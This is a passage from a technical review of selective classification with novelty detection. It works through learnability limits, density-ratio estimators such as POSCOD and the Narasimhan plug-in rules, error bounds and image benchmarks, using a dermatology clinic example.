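The skin-lesion model shows why. In the clinic described so far, most novel photographs look like pink nodules. Suppose a second clinic has the same familiar patients and training photographs, but its novel inputs are mostly seborrhoeic keratoses, harmless growths that can look like dark, uneven lesions. Of its novel photographs, 7% look like clear moles, 90% like dark lesions and 3% like pink nodules. Both clinics set $\alpha=0.5$ and a coverage floor of 85%, which all three selectors below meet exactly.

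| Photographs rejected | $J$ in the first clinic | $J$ in the second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Pink nodules | 0.094 | 0.529 |
| Dark lesions | 0.497 | 0.062 |
| A random half of each | 0.295 | 0.295 |

The first clinic should reject pink nodules and the second should reject dark lesions. No single selector suits both, because every selector with 85% coverage is at least 0.21 worse than the optimum in one of the two clinics.

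An algorithm given only familiar photographs receives samples from the same distribution in both clinics. Any selector it produces is bad for at least one clinic, so in one of them the algorithm produces a bad selector at least half the time, no matter how many familiar photographs it receives. A similar pair of novel distributions exists for every coverage floor and every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1.

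In the published proof, Franc and colleagues instead argue that an algorithm for SCOD would also solve the problem in which each outcome has an assigned loss, which an earlier theorem had shown to be impossible. As written, their argument has a gap because it sets the loss for rejecting a familiar input equal to the threshold $\lambda$, which changes with the distributions, whereas the losses in the earlier theorem are fixed. The comparison of two clinics does not need this step.

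### Earlier theorems on novelty detection

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves the earlier theorem, which first appeared in a 2022 conference paper. It treats all novel inputs as one extra class and assigns a loss to each kind of mistake. Its main argument depends on the novelty share $\pi$ being unknown. Familiar examples give no information about $\pi$, so one rule has to do well at every value of it. Near $\pi=0$, the rule must have almost the lowest possible loss on familiar inputs, which means accepting the pink nodules, but near $\pi=1$ it must have almost the lowest possible loss on novel inputs, which means rejecting them. Where familiar and novel inputs overlap, no rule can do both, even if its designer knows both densities exactly.

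SCOD with a coverage floor avoids this obstacle, since $\pi$ appears in neither the objective nor the constraint. But not knowing $p_O$ is enough to prevent learning. Fang and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem for the area under the ROC curve, a metric that does not depend on $\pi$. The theorem applies to any class of scoring functions in which two functions rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders.

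The problem remains even when familiar and novel inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues showed this for classes of rules with a finite VC dimension, under mild conditions, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the restriction on the class. Their result holds even if the number of examples may depend on the distribution. They also disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning whenever the class contains a perfect rule. Their counterexample uses rules that each reject a single point between 0 and 1 and accept all others. If every novel input falls on one such point, a perfect rule exists, but a learner cannot tell from familiar examples which point it is.

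Garov and Chaudhuri show that no method has an expected error rate below $\pi(1-\pi)$ for all pairs of non-overlapping distributions. When 10% of inputs are novel, this bound is 9%, one percentage point below the error rate of accepting every input.

### Assumptions that make learning possible

These theorems are about guarantees that hold for all distributions, or for all non-overlapping ones. A method can still succeed on the distributions found in practice, and a designer can prove that it will by making assumptions about those distributions.

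Garov and Chaudhuri examine several such assumptions. The simplest is that every novel input lies farther than a known distance from every familiar one. The selector can then accept any input within that distance of a training example. It never accepts a novel input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of known diameter, one sample size works for all distributions; otherwise, the required size depends on the distribution.

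A known limit on how quickly one of the two densities can change has much the same effect as a gap. For example, if the density of novel inputs is smooth and equals zero wherever familiar inputs occur, it must also be small nearby.

A third possibility is to assume that familiar inputs fill a convex region and accept everything inside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them. This works if the familiar inputs have a density, but it can fail badly without one. For example, if nearly all of them lie exactly on a circle, the hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so the selector rejects nearly every new familiar input.

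All these assumptions exclude overlap, so they are no use for pink nodules, which can be either familiar or novel.

### Uniform novel inputs

One assumption that does allow overlap is that novel inputs are spread evenly over the region where familiar inputs occur. If $p_O(x)=k$ throughout that region, then

$$g(x)=\frac{k}{p_I(x)}.$$

Under this assumption, rejecting inputs with a low familiar density is the same as rejecting those with a high ratio of novel to familiar density, and by the Neyman-Pearson lemma no novelty detector does better. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) use this argument to defend density-based detectors in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) had made the same observation as a criticism in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, noting that most work on novelty detection relied on the assumption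 without stating it.

For the joint problem, the optimal score becomes $r(x)+\mu k/p_I(x)$. Familiar data therefore determine it apart from the single number $\mu k$.

The assumption is easy to violate. Dark lesions and pink nodules each make up 15% of familiar photographs, so a threshold on familiar density cannot distinguish them, although their density ratios in the first clinic are 0.2 and 6. However, the argument also holds without exact uniformity, as long as $g(x)$ falls whenever $p_I(x)$ rises.

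Whether novel inputs are uniform also depends on how the inputs are measured. For example, novel lesions that are uniform in diameter are not uniform in squared diameter. Suppose the familiar density of lesion diameters is 0.05 per millimetre at 2 mm and 0.10 at 10 mm. A detector that rejects lesions with low familiar density rejects the small lesion first. If the software records squared diameter instead, each density is divided by twice the diameter, which gives 0.0125 for the small lesion and 0.005 for the large one, so the detector rejects the large lesion first. The density ratio is the same in both cases because $p_O$ changes by the same factor as $p_I$.

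Järve and colleagues suggest that there may always be a transformation that makes novel inputs uniformly distributed. This is generally true for continuous distributions, but constructing the transformation requires knowing $p_O$, which is unknown.

They looked for a better representation than pixels because earlier generative models of pixels often gave novel images a higher density than familiar ones. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise and can be used to calculate a density, on the internal features of an image classifier. The area under the ROC curve was 0.87 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, as the novel data, and 0.73 with the roles reversed. Density in feature space therefore helps distinguish novel images from familiar ones, but these results do not test whether novel images are uniformly distributed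 in that space. The difference between the two results also suggests that one representation may not suit every pair of datasets.

### What an unlabelled mixture adds

Blanchard and colleagues replace the assumption with more data. Besides familiar examples, they use an unlabelled mixture of inputs collected in use, with no record of which are novel. Dividing the density of this mixture by the familiar density gives

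$$\frac{p(x)}{p_I(x)}=(1-\pi)+\pi\,g(x).$$

For any $\pi>0$, the left-hand side increases with $g(x)$, so both rank inputs in the same order. A designer can estimate the left-hand side by training a classifier to distinguish the mixture from the familiar sample, without examples labelled as novel or assumptions about the shape of $p_O$.

The two clinics lacked this information. In the first clinic, at a novelty share of 10%, pink nodules make up 15% of familiar photographs but 22.5% of all photographs. Dark lesions show the same excess in the second clinic. A single Merkel cell carcinoma is hard to notice among many similar basal cell carcinomas, but a large number of Merkel cell carcinomas makes pink nodules more common than they are among familiar photographs.

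The method needs more data when novel inputs are rare. Blanchard and colleagues show that errors in solving the substitute problem can grow by a factor of $1/\pi$. If the novelty share $\pi$ is 1%, a selector that accepts 0.1 percentage points more of the mixture than necessary may accept 10 percentage points more of the novel inputs. If the share is zero, the mixture contains no information about novelty. For that case, they add a few artificial, uniformly distributed points to the mixture, so that the method reduces to thresholding the familiar density.

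The mixture must also resemble the inputs the classifier will later receive. The share of novel inputs can change, but the kinds of novel input must stay the same, because photographs collected before a new disease appears contain no examples of it. If a clinic buys a new camera, photographs of familiar lesions taken with it will differ from the training data, and the method will count them as novel.

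### When the mixture reveals the novelty share

The joint rule depends on the scale of $g$ as well as on how $g$ orders the inputs. Recovering that scale from $p(x)/p_I(x)$ requires knowing $\pi$, the novelty share of the mixture, which the data do not always determine.

In the first clinic, for example, 63.7% of the photographs are clear moles, 13.8% are dark lesions and 22.5% are pink nodules. Among its familiar photographs, the shares are 70%, 15% and 15%. Each row below reproduces these figures exactly.

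| Novelty share | Novel: clear moles | Novel: dark lesions | Novel: pink nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0% | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| 10% (the true share) | 7% | 3% | 90% |
| 50% | 57.4% | 12.6% | 30% |

Even with unlimited photographs, nobody could tell from these data which row is true. All three rows rank pink nodules as the most likely to be novel and clear moles as the least likely, so the choice of row would not affect a novelty detector, but it would affect the joint rule. With the clinic's original losses, the model should label clear moles if the share is below about 23% and reject every photograph if it is higher. With a fixed weight of $\mu=0.2$, it should reject pink nodules before dark lesions if the share is 10%, but dark lesions first if it is 50%.

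The ambiguity arises because part of the novel distribution can be an exact copy of the familiar one. In the second row, one tenth of the novel photographs have the same proportions as the familiar photographs. This tenth consists of moles (7% of all novel photographs), dark lesions (1.5%) and pink nodules (1.5%). Counting it as familiar gives the first row, and counting additional familiar photographs as novel gives the third.

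Blanchard and colleagues call a novel distribution proper if it contains no such hidden portion of the familiar one. They prove that, if the mixture differs from the familiar distribution, exactly one way of splitting it has a proper novel part, and that its share is the smallest that fits the data. For a finite set of inputs, this share is

$$\pi^*=1-\min_x\frac{p(x)}{p_I(x)}=\pi\,\big(1-\min_x g(x)\big).$$

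The formula gives the true share of novel inputs only if the density ratio $g(x)$ is 0 for some kind of familiar input, meaning that novel inputs never resemble that kind. In the clinic, the smallest ratio is 0.1, for clear moles, so the formula gives 9% instead of 10%. This error would rarely matter, but the estimate can be far too low if novel inputs resemble every kind of familiar input. Franc and colleagues, whose own estimator requires that $g(x)=0$ for some kind of familiar input, consider this condition realistic for most applications.

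Even when the condition holds, finite samples provide only one-sided guarantees. Blanchard and colleagues derive a lower confidence bound on $\pi$ that is valid for all distributions, and an estimator that converges to the true share, though no rate of convergence holds for all distributions. They also prove that no useful upper bound is valid for all distributions when the set of possible inputs is infinite, because novel inputs can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from familiar ones. A clinic can therefore establish from its photographs that at least 5% are novel, but it would need a further assumption, or a dermatologist to check a sample, to establish that at most 5% are.

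## Estimators built from the optimal rule

A designer who has data but does not know the densities can estimate $r(x)$ and $g(x)$ and put the estimates into the optimal rule. Statisticians call the result a plug-in estimator. Under 0/1 loss, the usual estimate of the conditional risk, $\hat r(x)$, is one minus the softmax confidence. For other losses, the designer averages the loss over the estimated class probabilities.

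The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain $\hat g(x)$, the estimate of the density ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues proposed a black-box estimator, which takes $\hat g$ from an existing novelty score, and a loss-based estimator, which learns it from an unlabelled mixture. In 2024, Franc and colleagues introduced POSCOD, which also learns from a mixture but uses a different model.

### The black-box estimator

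Let $M(x)$ be softmax confidence and $z(x)$ a novelty score that is high for familiar inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues treat $z(x)$ as an estimate of $p_I(x)/p_O(x)$, the inverse of $g(x)$. Replacing $r$ with $1-M$ and $g$ with $1/z$ in the optimal rule and rearranging gives their black-box rule, which rejects $x$ when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,M(x)+c_{\text{out}}\Big(-\frac{1}{z(x)}\Big)<1-2c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}.$$

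The transform $-1/z$ inverts the familiar-to-novel ratio $z$ into a novel-to-familiar one and negates it, so that high values favour acceptance, as they do for $M$. If $M$ and $z$ are exact, the rule is optimal. For a pink nodule in the first clinic, $M=0.96$ and $z=1/6$, so the left-hand side is 0.22. This is below the threshold of 0.61, so the model rejects the photograph.

Training requires only familiar data if the novelty score does too. Familiar data alone still cannot determine $g$, by the earlier theorem, so any score computed from it relies on an implicit assumption about what novel inputs look like. The accuracy of that assumption limits how well the black-box rule can perform.

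The rule also requires the score to be on the scale of a density ratio, which few novelty scores are. One score that Narasimhan and colleagues used is the sum of the absolute values of a network's internal features. If this sum is 40 for a typical familiar image and 20 for a typical novel one, the clinic's weight of 0.111 gives novelty terms of 0.003 and 0.006. Their difference has as much effect as a change of 0.3 percentage points in softmax confidence, so the rule is almost the same as Chow's. In units a thousand times larger, the scores become 0.04 and 0.02 and the novelty terms become 2.8 and 5.6, so with a rejection cost of 0.2 the model rejects both images. The choice of unit does not affect how well the score separates familiar from novel images, so the problem would not show up on an ROC curve.

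The failure is worse when a score can be negative, because $-1/z$ rises on each side of zero but jumps from plus infinity to minus infinity at zero. Suppose a detector outputs the log density ratio, $\log(p_I/p_O)$, which orders the photographs perfectly.

| Kind of photograph | $\log(p_I/p_O)$ | $1/z$ | True $g$ | $\hat r+0.111/z$ | $r+0.111\,g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mole | 2.30 | 0.43 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
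| Dark, uneven lesion | 1.61 | 0.62 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Pink nodule | −1.79 | −0.56 | 6 | −0.02 | 0.71 |

The rule now treats photographs of pink nodules as the safest to label. The designer knows that this score is a logarithm, so taking its exponential first would fix the problem. For most scores, however, nobody knows which transform would produce a density ratio, and finding out requires some data on novel inputs.

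Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that their plug-in rules often did worse than SIRC with the same novelty score when their estimates of the density ratio were inaccurate. One likely reason is that SIRC's usual settings standardise the score on familiar data, so changing the score's units has no effect.

### Choosing the constants

Narasimhan and colleagues calculate the constants $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ from the rejection budget and the weight $\alpha$ on novel acceptance. A single multiplier $\nu$ sets both constants, and the rule rejects $x$ when

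$$(1-\alpha)\,\hat r(x)+(\alpha-\nu\pi)\,\hat g(x)>\nu(1-\pi).$$

The paper's appendix on hyper-parameters swaps the expressions for the two constants. In the first clinic, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\pi=0.1$, the rule rejects everything when $\nu$ is below 0.07. When $\nu$ is between 0.07 and 0.33, it rejects dark lesions and pink nodules, which together make up 36% of photographs. When $\nu$ is between 0.33 and 2.01, it rejects only pink nodules, which make up 22.5%. A clinic that can refer 30% of its patients would choose a value of $\nu$ in the last range.

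Trying many values of $\nu$ takes little computation because the estimates $\hat r$ and $\hat g$ stay the same. Measuring the fraction rejected requires a sample that resembles the inputs in use, but its members need not be labeled as novel or not. The formula also contains the novelty share $\pi$. Narasimhan and colleagues assumed it was known in their experiments and reported that the results were not sensitive to its value.

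### Learning the ratio from a mixture

The loss-based estimator avoids the problem of scale by training a network to estimate the ratio itself. The network has two kinds of output: the usual class scores $f(x)$ and a single number $s(x)$. If clean samples of both familiar and novel inputs were available, the quantity to minimise would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_I}\big[\ell_{\text{mc}}(y,f(x))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p_I}\big[\log(1+e^{-s(x)})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p_O}\big[\log(1+e^{s(x)})\big].$$

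The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classification. The other two train $s$ to be high on familiar inputs and low on novel ones. At a single input, they contribute $p_I\log(1+e^{-s})+p_O\log(1+e^{s})$. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $e^{s}=p_I/p_O$, so $e^{-s(x)}=g(x)$ at the minimum.

Clean samples of novel inputs are rare, so Narasimhan and colleagues replace them with an unlabelled mixture, an approach they take from a 2022 paper by Katz-Samuels and colleagues on training novelty detectors. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the novelty share of the mixture, which may differ from the share $\pi$ that the classifier later meets. The same calculation now gives

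$$e^{-s(x)}=w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p_I(x)}=(1-\tilde\pi)+\tilde\pi\,g(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of the mixture. Solving for $g$ gives the correction in their Lemma G.1:

$$g(x)=\frac{w(x)-(1-\tilde\pi)}{\tilde\pi}.$$

The method estimates $\tilde\pi$ from a set of inputs that are certain to be familiar, meaning that $p_O(x)=0$ for each. For these inputs, $w(x)=1-\tilde\pi$, so the average of $e^{-s(x)}$ over the set estimates the familiar share of the mixture.

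In the first clinic, $w$ is 0.91 for clear moles, so if a dermatologist picks out textbook moles as certain to be familiar, the estimated novelty share is 9%. This is the same slight underestimate as before.

| Kind of photograph | $w$ | $\hat g$ if $\tilde\pi=0.10$ | $\hat g$ if $\tilde\pi=0.09$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mole | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Dark, uneven lesion | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Pink nodule | 1.50 | 6.00 | 6.56 |

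The error is small, and with the clinic's losses it changes no decision. In their experiments, however, Narasimhan and colleagues did not select such inputs by hand. They used a random sample of familiar images, which meets the condition only if familiar and novel inputs never overlap. For a random familiar photograph in the clinic, the expected value of $w$ is

$$0.70\times0.91+0.15\times0.92+0.15\times1.50=1.$$

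The estimated novelty share is therefore zero, and the correction divides by zero. This happens because the average of $p/p_I$ over familiar inputs equals the fraction of the mixture that falls where familiar inputs occur, and every photograph in the clinic falls there. If half of the novel inputs fell outside that region, the estimate would be half the true share. Random familiar examples are a poor choice for detecting Merkel cell carcinoma, though they may be adequate for telling photographs of animals from house numbers.

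Dividing by $\tilde\pi$ also magnifies errors in $w$. If the network estimates $w=0.95$ for dark lesions instead of 0.92, the estimated density ratio $\hat g$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when $\tilde\pi=0.1$. When $\tilde\pi=0.01$, the same error of 0.03 adds 3 to $\hat g$. Underestimating $w$ can make $\hat g$ negative, even though a density ratio cannot be negative.

The magnification is harmless in one important case. Suppose the user assigns a loss to each outcome and the mixture has the same novelty share as future inputs, so $\tilde\pi=\pi$. The novelty term in the optimal rule then simplifies to

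$$(\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x)=(\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3)\Big(\frac{w(x)}{1-\pi}-1\Big).$$

The denominator no longer contains a small number, so an error of 0.03 in $w$ changes the term by about 0.03 times the extra loss $\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3$, even if novel inputs are very rare. The error is magnified again when the user sets the weight $\mu$ in another way, such as through the weighted-sum formulation.

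### One network with a reject class

Narasimhan and colleagues also describe a coupled loss, which trains a single classifier with an extra class called "reject". Each familiar example counts once under its own label and again, with weight $1-\varepsilon_1$, under "reject". Each novel example counts under "reject" with weight $\mu$. At the minimum of the cross-entropy loss, the outputs at $x$ are proportional to $p_I(y\mid x)$ for the known classes and to

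$$1-\varepsilon_1+\mu\,g(x)$$

for the reject class. Choosing the largest output therefore applies the confidence threshold from Lemma 3.1, which varies with the input. For a pink nodule, the reject class gets 1.47 against 0.96 for basal cell carcinoma. (The paper prints the weights as $1-c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$, which match the optimal rule only if both costs are relative to a misclassification loss of 1.)

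This version doesn't need to compute the density ratio, but it fixes the costs during training. A clinic that changes its referral cost must retrain the network, whereas the other estimators need only a new weight or threshold.

### POSCOD and the corrected sigmoid

Franc and colleagues also train a model to distinguish familiar examples from a mixture, but they change the function that converts its output into a probability. Suppose a designer pools $m$ familiar examples with $n$ examples from the mixture. The probability that an input $x$ in the pool came from the familiar sample is

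$$\frac{m\,p_I(x)}{m\,p_I(x)+n\,p(x)}=\frac{1}{1+\frac{n}{m}(1-\tilde\pi)+\frac{n}{m}\,\tilde\pi\,g(x)}.$$

The middle term in the denominator is a constant that arises because the mixture also contains familiar inputs, which are indistinguishable from the labelled sample. Even where $g(x)=0$, the probability therefore cannot exceed $1/(1+\frac{n}{m}(1-\tilde\pi))$, which is 0.526 when the two samples are the same size and the novelty share is 10%.

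An ordinary sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{v})$, has no such ceiling. When $v$ is a linear function of the features, its output approaches 1 as the features move away from the novel side. The corrected sigmoid adds the missing constant:

$$P(\text{familiar sample}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+|a|+\exp\!\big(\theta^{\top}[\phi(x);1]\big)}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is a vector of features, usually taken from the classifier, with a 1 appended for the intercept. Training finds the weights $\theta$ and the number $a$ together by minimising binary cross-entropy. An ordinary sigmoid is the special case $a=0$, which is correct only if the mixture contains no familiar inputs.

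A similar function appeared earlier in positive-unlabelled learning, where a classifier learns from labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled sample of both. According to *Positive and unlabelled machine learning reveals new fast radio burst repeater candidates* (2024), Jaskie, Elkan and Spanias proposed a modified logistic regression for this problem in 2019, with $b^2$ in place of $|a|$ and a similar upper bound, $1/(1+b^2)$.

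### When the corrected sigmoid is exact

Theorem 4 of the 2024 paper gives a case in which the model is exactly right. Suppose the features of familiar inputs have a normal distribution with mean $m_I$, and those of novel inputs have one with mean $m_O$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The quadratic terms in the two log densities are then identical and cancel, leaving

$$\log g(x)=(m_O-m_I)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x)-\tfrac12\big(m_O^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}m_O-m_I^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}m_I\big).$$

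This is linear in the features, so an exponential of a linear function can represent $\frac{n}{m}\tilde\pi g(x)$ exactly, and $a$ supplies the constant.

For example, suppose a single feature has variance 1, with mean 0 for familiar inputs and mean 2 for novel inputs. Then $g=e^{2\phi-2}$. With equal samples and $\tilde\pi=0.1$, the correct values are as follows.

| Feature value | $g$ | Probability of familiar sample | Log odds of mixture |
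|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.002 | 0.526 | −0.11 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.523 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.379 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 403 | 0.024 | 3.72 |

The log odds in the last column hardly change between −2 and 0 and then rise more and more steeply. An ordinary sigmoid with a linear input can't fit both ends with any choice of weights, because it requires the log odds to rise in equal steps.

Franc and colleagues point out that normally distributed features are sufficient but not necessary for the model to be exact. It is exact whenever $\log g$ is linear in the features. The normal case is still restrictive, because it treats all familiar inputs as one group. The features of a classifier with many classes tend to form a separate cluster for each class, and separating out novel inputs that lie between clusters would need a curved boundary. Letting the features change during training can help. Franc and colleagues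 retrained the whole network to estimate the ratio on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but trained only the last layer on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

### Reading the novelty share from $a$

Matching the two formulas gives $|a|=\frac{n}{m}(1-\tilde\pi)$, and therefore

$$\tilde\pi=1-|a|\,\frac{m}{n}.$$

Suppose a clinic has 6,000 familiar photographs and 3,000 from the mixture, and training finds $|a|=0.45$. The estimated novelty share is $1-0.45\times(6{,}000/3{,}000)=10\%$. The designer does not have to pick out inputs that are certain to be familiar, but the model must extrapolate to what the probability would be if $g$ were zero.

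Small errors in $a$ matter when novel inputs are rare. If training gives 0.46 instead of 0.45, the estimated share falls from 10% to 8%. If it gives more than 0.50, the estimate is negative. This can happen because the absolute value keeps the constant from being negative, but the model sets no upper limit on $|a|$.

The share matters because it sets the scale of the density ratio. Dividing the two probabilities that the model outputs gives the estimate

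$$\hat g(x)=\frac{P(\text{mixture}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar sample}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{m}{n\,\tilde\pi},$$

which equals $g(x)+(1-\tilde\pi)/\tilde\pi$ if the model is exact. Franc and colleagues leave the extra constant in because it raises every score equally, and a threshold chosen from the data rises with it.

An ordinary sigmoid does not estimate the share. A designer who takes $a=0$ literally assumes $\tilde\pi=1$ and so uses $w(x)=(1-\tilde\pi)+\tilde\pi g(x)$ in place of $g(x)$. The constant $1-\tilde\pi$ does no harm when the threshold comes from the data, but the weight on novelty is multiplied by $\tilde\pi$, which makes it too small. In the first clinic, a coverage floor of 90% and $\alpha=0.3$ give a weight of 0.39, and the optimal selector rejects pink nodules before dark lesions. The mistaken weight is 0.039, below the switching point of 0.062, so the order reverses.

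Franc and colleagues criticize earlier work, including that of Narasimhan and colleagues, for the function's shape and for the missing share. The first criticism is fair when the features are fixed, but a flexible network can learn a curved $s(x)$ and fit the log odds without the extra constant. The second does not apply to the loss-based estimator as published in 2024, which estimates the share in a separate step.

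### Setting the threshold on familiar data

POSCOD puts $\hat r$ and $\hat g$ into the score for the weighted-sum problem, whose weight depends only on $\alpha$ and the coverage floor. To set the threshold, the only remaining unknown, the designer scores a set of familiar examples and picks the value that the required fraction of them score at or below. With 10,000 examples and a floor of 90%, this is the 9,000th-lowest score. This step doesn't require novel examples or knowledge of what share of inputs will be novel in use. A selector trained on a mixture with 50% novel inputs can therefore be used in a clinic where 5% are novel, as long as the novel inputs are of the same kinds.

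In the first clinic, with $\alpha=0.5$, a floor of 90% and $\tilde\pi=0.1$, POSCOD's version of $\hat g$ adds 9 to each exact ratio and so 8.1 to each score. This doesn't change the order of the scores or the selector. But with a threshold fixed in advance, such as a rejection cost of 0.2, the model would reject every photograph. A user who assigns a loss to each outcome therefore has to subtract the constant before applying the threshold.

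The published algorithm sets the threshold on the same familiar examples it uses for training. Networks are usually more confident on their training examples than on new ones, so the training scores are too low. This makes the threshold too low, and coverage in use falls below the floor. Setting the threshold on familiar examples held out from training avoids the problem. With 10,000 held-out examples and a floor of 90%, sampling error usually changes coverage by less than 0.6 percentage points.

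Franc and colleagues expect POSCOD to fail when the mixture contains almost no novel inputs. The estimated share of novel inputs is then close to zero, and because $\hat g$ divides by this share, a small error in it can change the scale of the novelty term by a large factor.

### How estimation errors affect the loss

Narasimhan and colleagues proved that a plug-in rule is nearly optimal if its estimates are nearly right. Their bound does not use the density ratio directly but the transformed ratio

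$$v(x)=\frac{p_I(x)}{p_I(x)+p_O(x)}=\frac{1}{1+g(x)},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. The transform reflects which errors matter. Estimating $g=60$ when the truth is 50 changes $v$ by 0.003, and the model would almost certainly reject the input either way. Estimating 1 when the truth is 2 changes $v$ by 0.17.

Let $L$ be the objective with constants $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$, and let $\mathbb{E}_*$ be the average over a distribution in which half the inputs are familiar and half are novel. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2024, Lemma 4.1 states that

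$$L(\hat h,\hat c)-L(h^*,c^*)\le4\,\mathbb{E}_*\Big[\sum_y\big|p_I(y\mid x)-\hat p(y\mid x)\big|+\big|v(x)-\hat v(x)\big|\Big].$$

The left-hand side is the excess risk, the loss from using estimates instead of the true quantities. The constants differ between the main text, the restatement in the appendix and the end of the proof, and the proof mishandles the product of two estimated quantities. A direct argument shows that the bound in the main text is nevertheless correct. At each input, the plug-in rule picks the action that looks cheapest. The true cost of that action can exceed the lowest possible cost by no more than the errors in the two estimated costs combined. Adding these errors up over all inputs gives the tighter bound

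$$\mathbb{E}_{p_I}\Big[\sum_y\big|p_I(y\mid x)-\hat p(y\mid x)\big|\Big]+4\,\mathbb{E}_*\big|v(x)-\hat v(x)\big|.$$

In this form, errors in the class probabilities matter only on familiar inputs. This is an advantage because a classifier's probabilities are unreliable for inputs unlike any in its training data.

Lemma 4.2 connects these errors to the training losses. Let $\Delta_{\text{mc}}$ be the amount by which the classification loss exceeds its lowest possible value, and $\Delta_{\text{bc}}$ the same for the loss that separates familiar from novel inputs. Then

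$$\mathbb{E}_{p_I}\Big[\sum_y|p_I(y\mid x)-\hat p(y\mid x)|\Big]\le\sqrt{2\Delta_{\text{mc}}},\qquad\mathbb{E}_*|v(x)-\hat v(x)|\le\sqrt{\Delta_{\text{bc}}/2}.$$

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions can be when their relative entropy is small. If both excess losses are 0.02, the two errors are at most 0.2 and 0.1, and the excess risk is at most 0.6. Because this limit scales with the square roots of the excess losses, reducing it to 0.06 requires reducing both of them to 0.0002.

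Bounds this large are too loose to certify a system. Suppose the first clinic has exact class probabilities but estimates the density ratio of pink nodules as 1 instead of 6. The model then labels these nodules instead of rejecting them, and its loss per 1,000 photographs rises from 74 to 142. The bound allows an increase of 885, although rejecting every photograph would give a loss of only 180. The lemmas are still useful because they prove that the excess risk goes to zero as the estimates improve.

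### What the bounds do not cover

A designer cannot calculate the bounds from a validation set, because the lowest possible loss is unknown. A classification loss of 0.5 could mean that the network is poor or that the classes overlap.

More data reduces the errors slowly, because the finite-sample terms that Lemma E.1 adds shrink in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size. Reducing them tenfold takes 10,000 times as many examples. The lemma also contains a term for networks that cannot represent the true probabilities or the true ratio, and more data does not reduce this term.

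Lemmas 4.2 and E.1 assume a clean sample of novel inputs, so neither covers the step from a mixture to the density ratio. An error of 0.01 in $w$ for dark lesions changes $\hat v$ from 0.83 to 0.77 if the mixture's novelty share is 10%, but to 0.45 if it is 1%. Any error in the estimated share adds to this. The lemmas also don't cover how far an off-the-shelf novelty score is from a density ratio, which is likely to be the largest error for the black-box estimator. POSCOD has a different kind of guarantee in Theorem 4, which gives the conditions under which the model is exact but not how much a user loses when it is wrong.

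The bounds also concern average loss, and Narasimhan and colleagues caution that a rule with a low overall loss may do worse for some groups. They cite evidence that rejecting by softmax confidence can widen existing accuracy gaps between groups. For example, a clinic's classifier could have a small excess risk overall and still make most of its errors on one skin type.

In the lemmas, $p_O$ is the distribution of novel inputs that the classifier meets in use. If this distribution changes after training, $\hat v$ converges to the wrong function, and more of the old data cannot correct it. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest that this is why their black-box estimators often did better than the loss-based one when the novel images in training and testing came from different sources, even though the black-box estimators had learned nothing from novel images. POSCOD has the same weakness.

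## What image benchmarks show

The error bounds guarantee that plug-in rules work well when their estimates are good, but not that estimates for real images are good enough. Researchers test this with benchmarks built from public image collections. They train a classifier on one collection, whose classes count as familiar, then test it on a mix of new images from that collection and images from another, whose classes count as novel.

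The familiar collection is usually CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Researchers call novel images "near" if they resemble the familiar ones and "far" if they do not. For ImageNet, the standard near collections are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far collections include wildlife photographs from iNaturalist and close-ups of textures.

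Most of the evidence on combining scores for misclassification and novelty comes from four studies. The most recent, from March 2026, is *From Misclassifications to Outliers* by Li, Sha and colleagues.

| Study | Familiar images | Networks | Novel images available before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-100, ImageNet | ResNet-56, ResNet-101 | none, or an unlabelled mixture |
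| Franc and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | none, or images from the test collections |
| Heng and Soh, 2025 | ImageNet | CLIP, EVA, ResNet-50 | none for computing the scores |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-100, ImageNet | ResNet-18, DeiT-B, DINOv3 | a validation set for choosing settings |

Each study measures loss differently, so results are comparable only within a study. Unless noted otherwise, lower numbers are better.

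### Ready-made novelty scores

In an early test, pairing two scores gave only a small gain over the best single score. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) used CIFAR-10 for the known classes and CIFAR-100 for the novel ones. The selective risk was 0.00652 with the paired scores and 0.00665 with the best single score. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the difference is about one wrong label.

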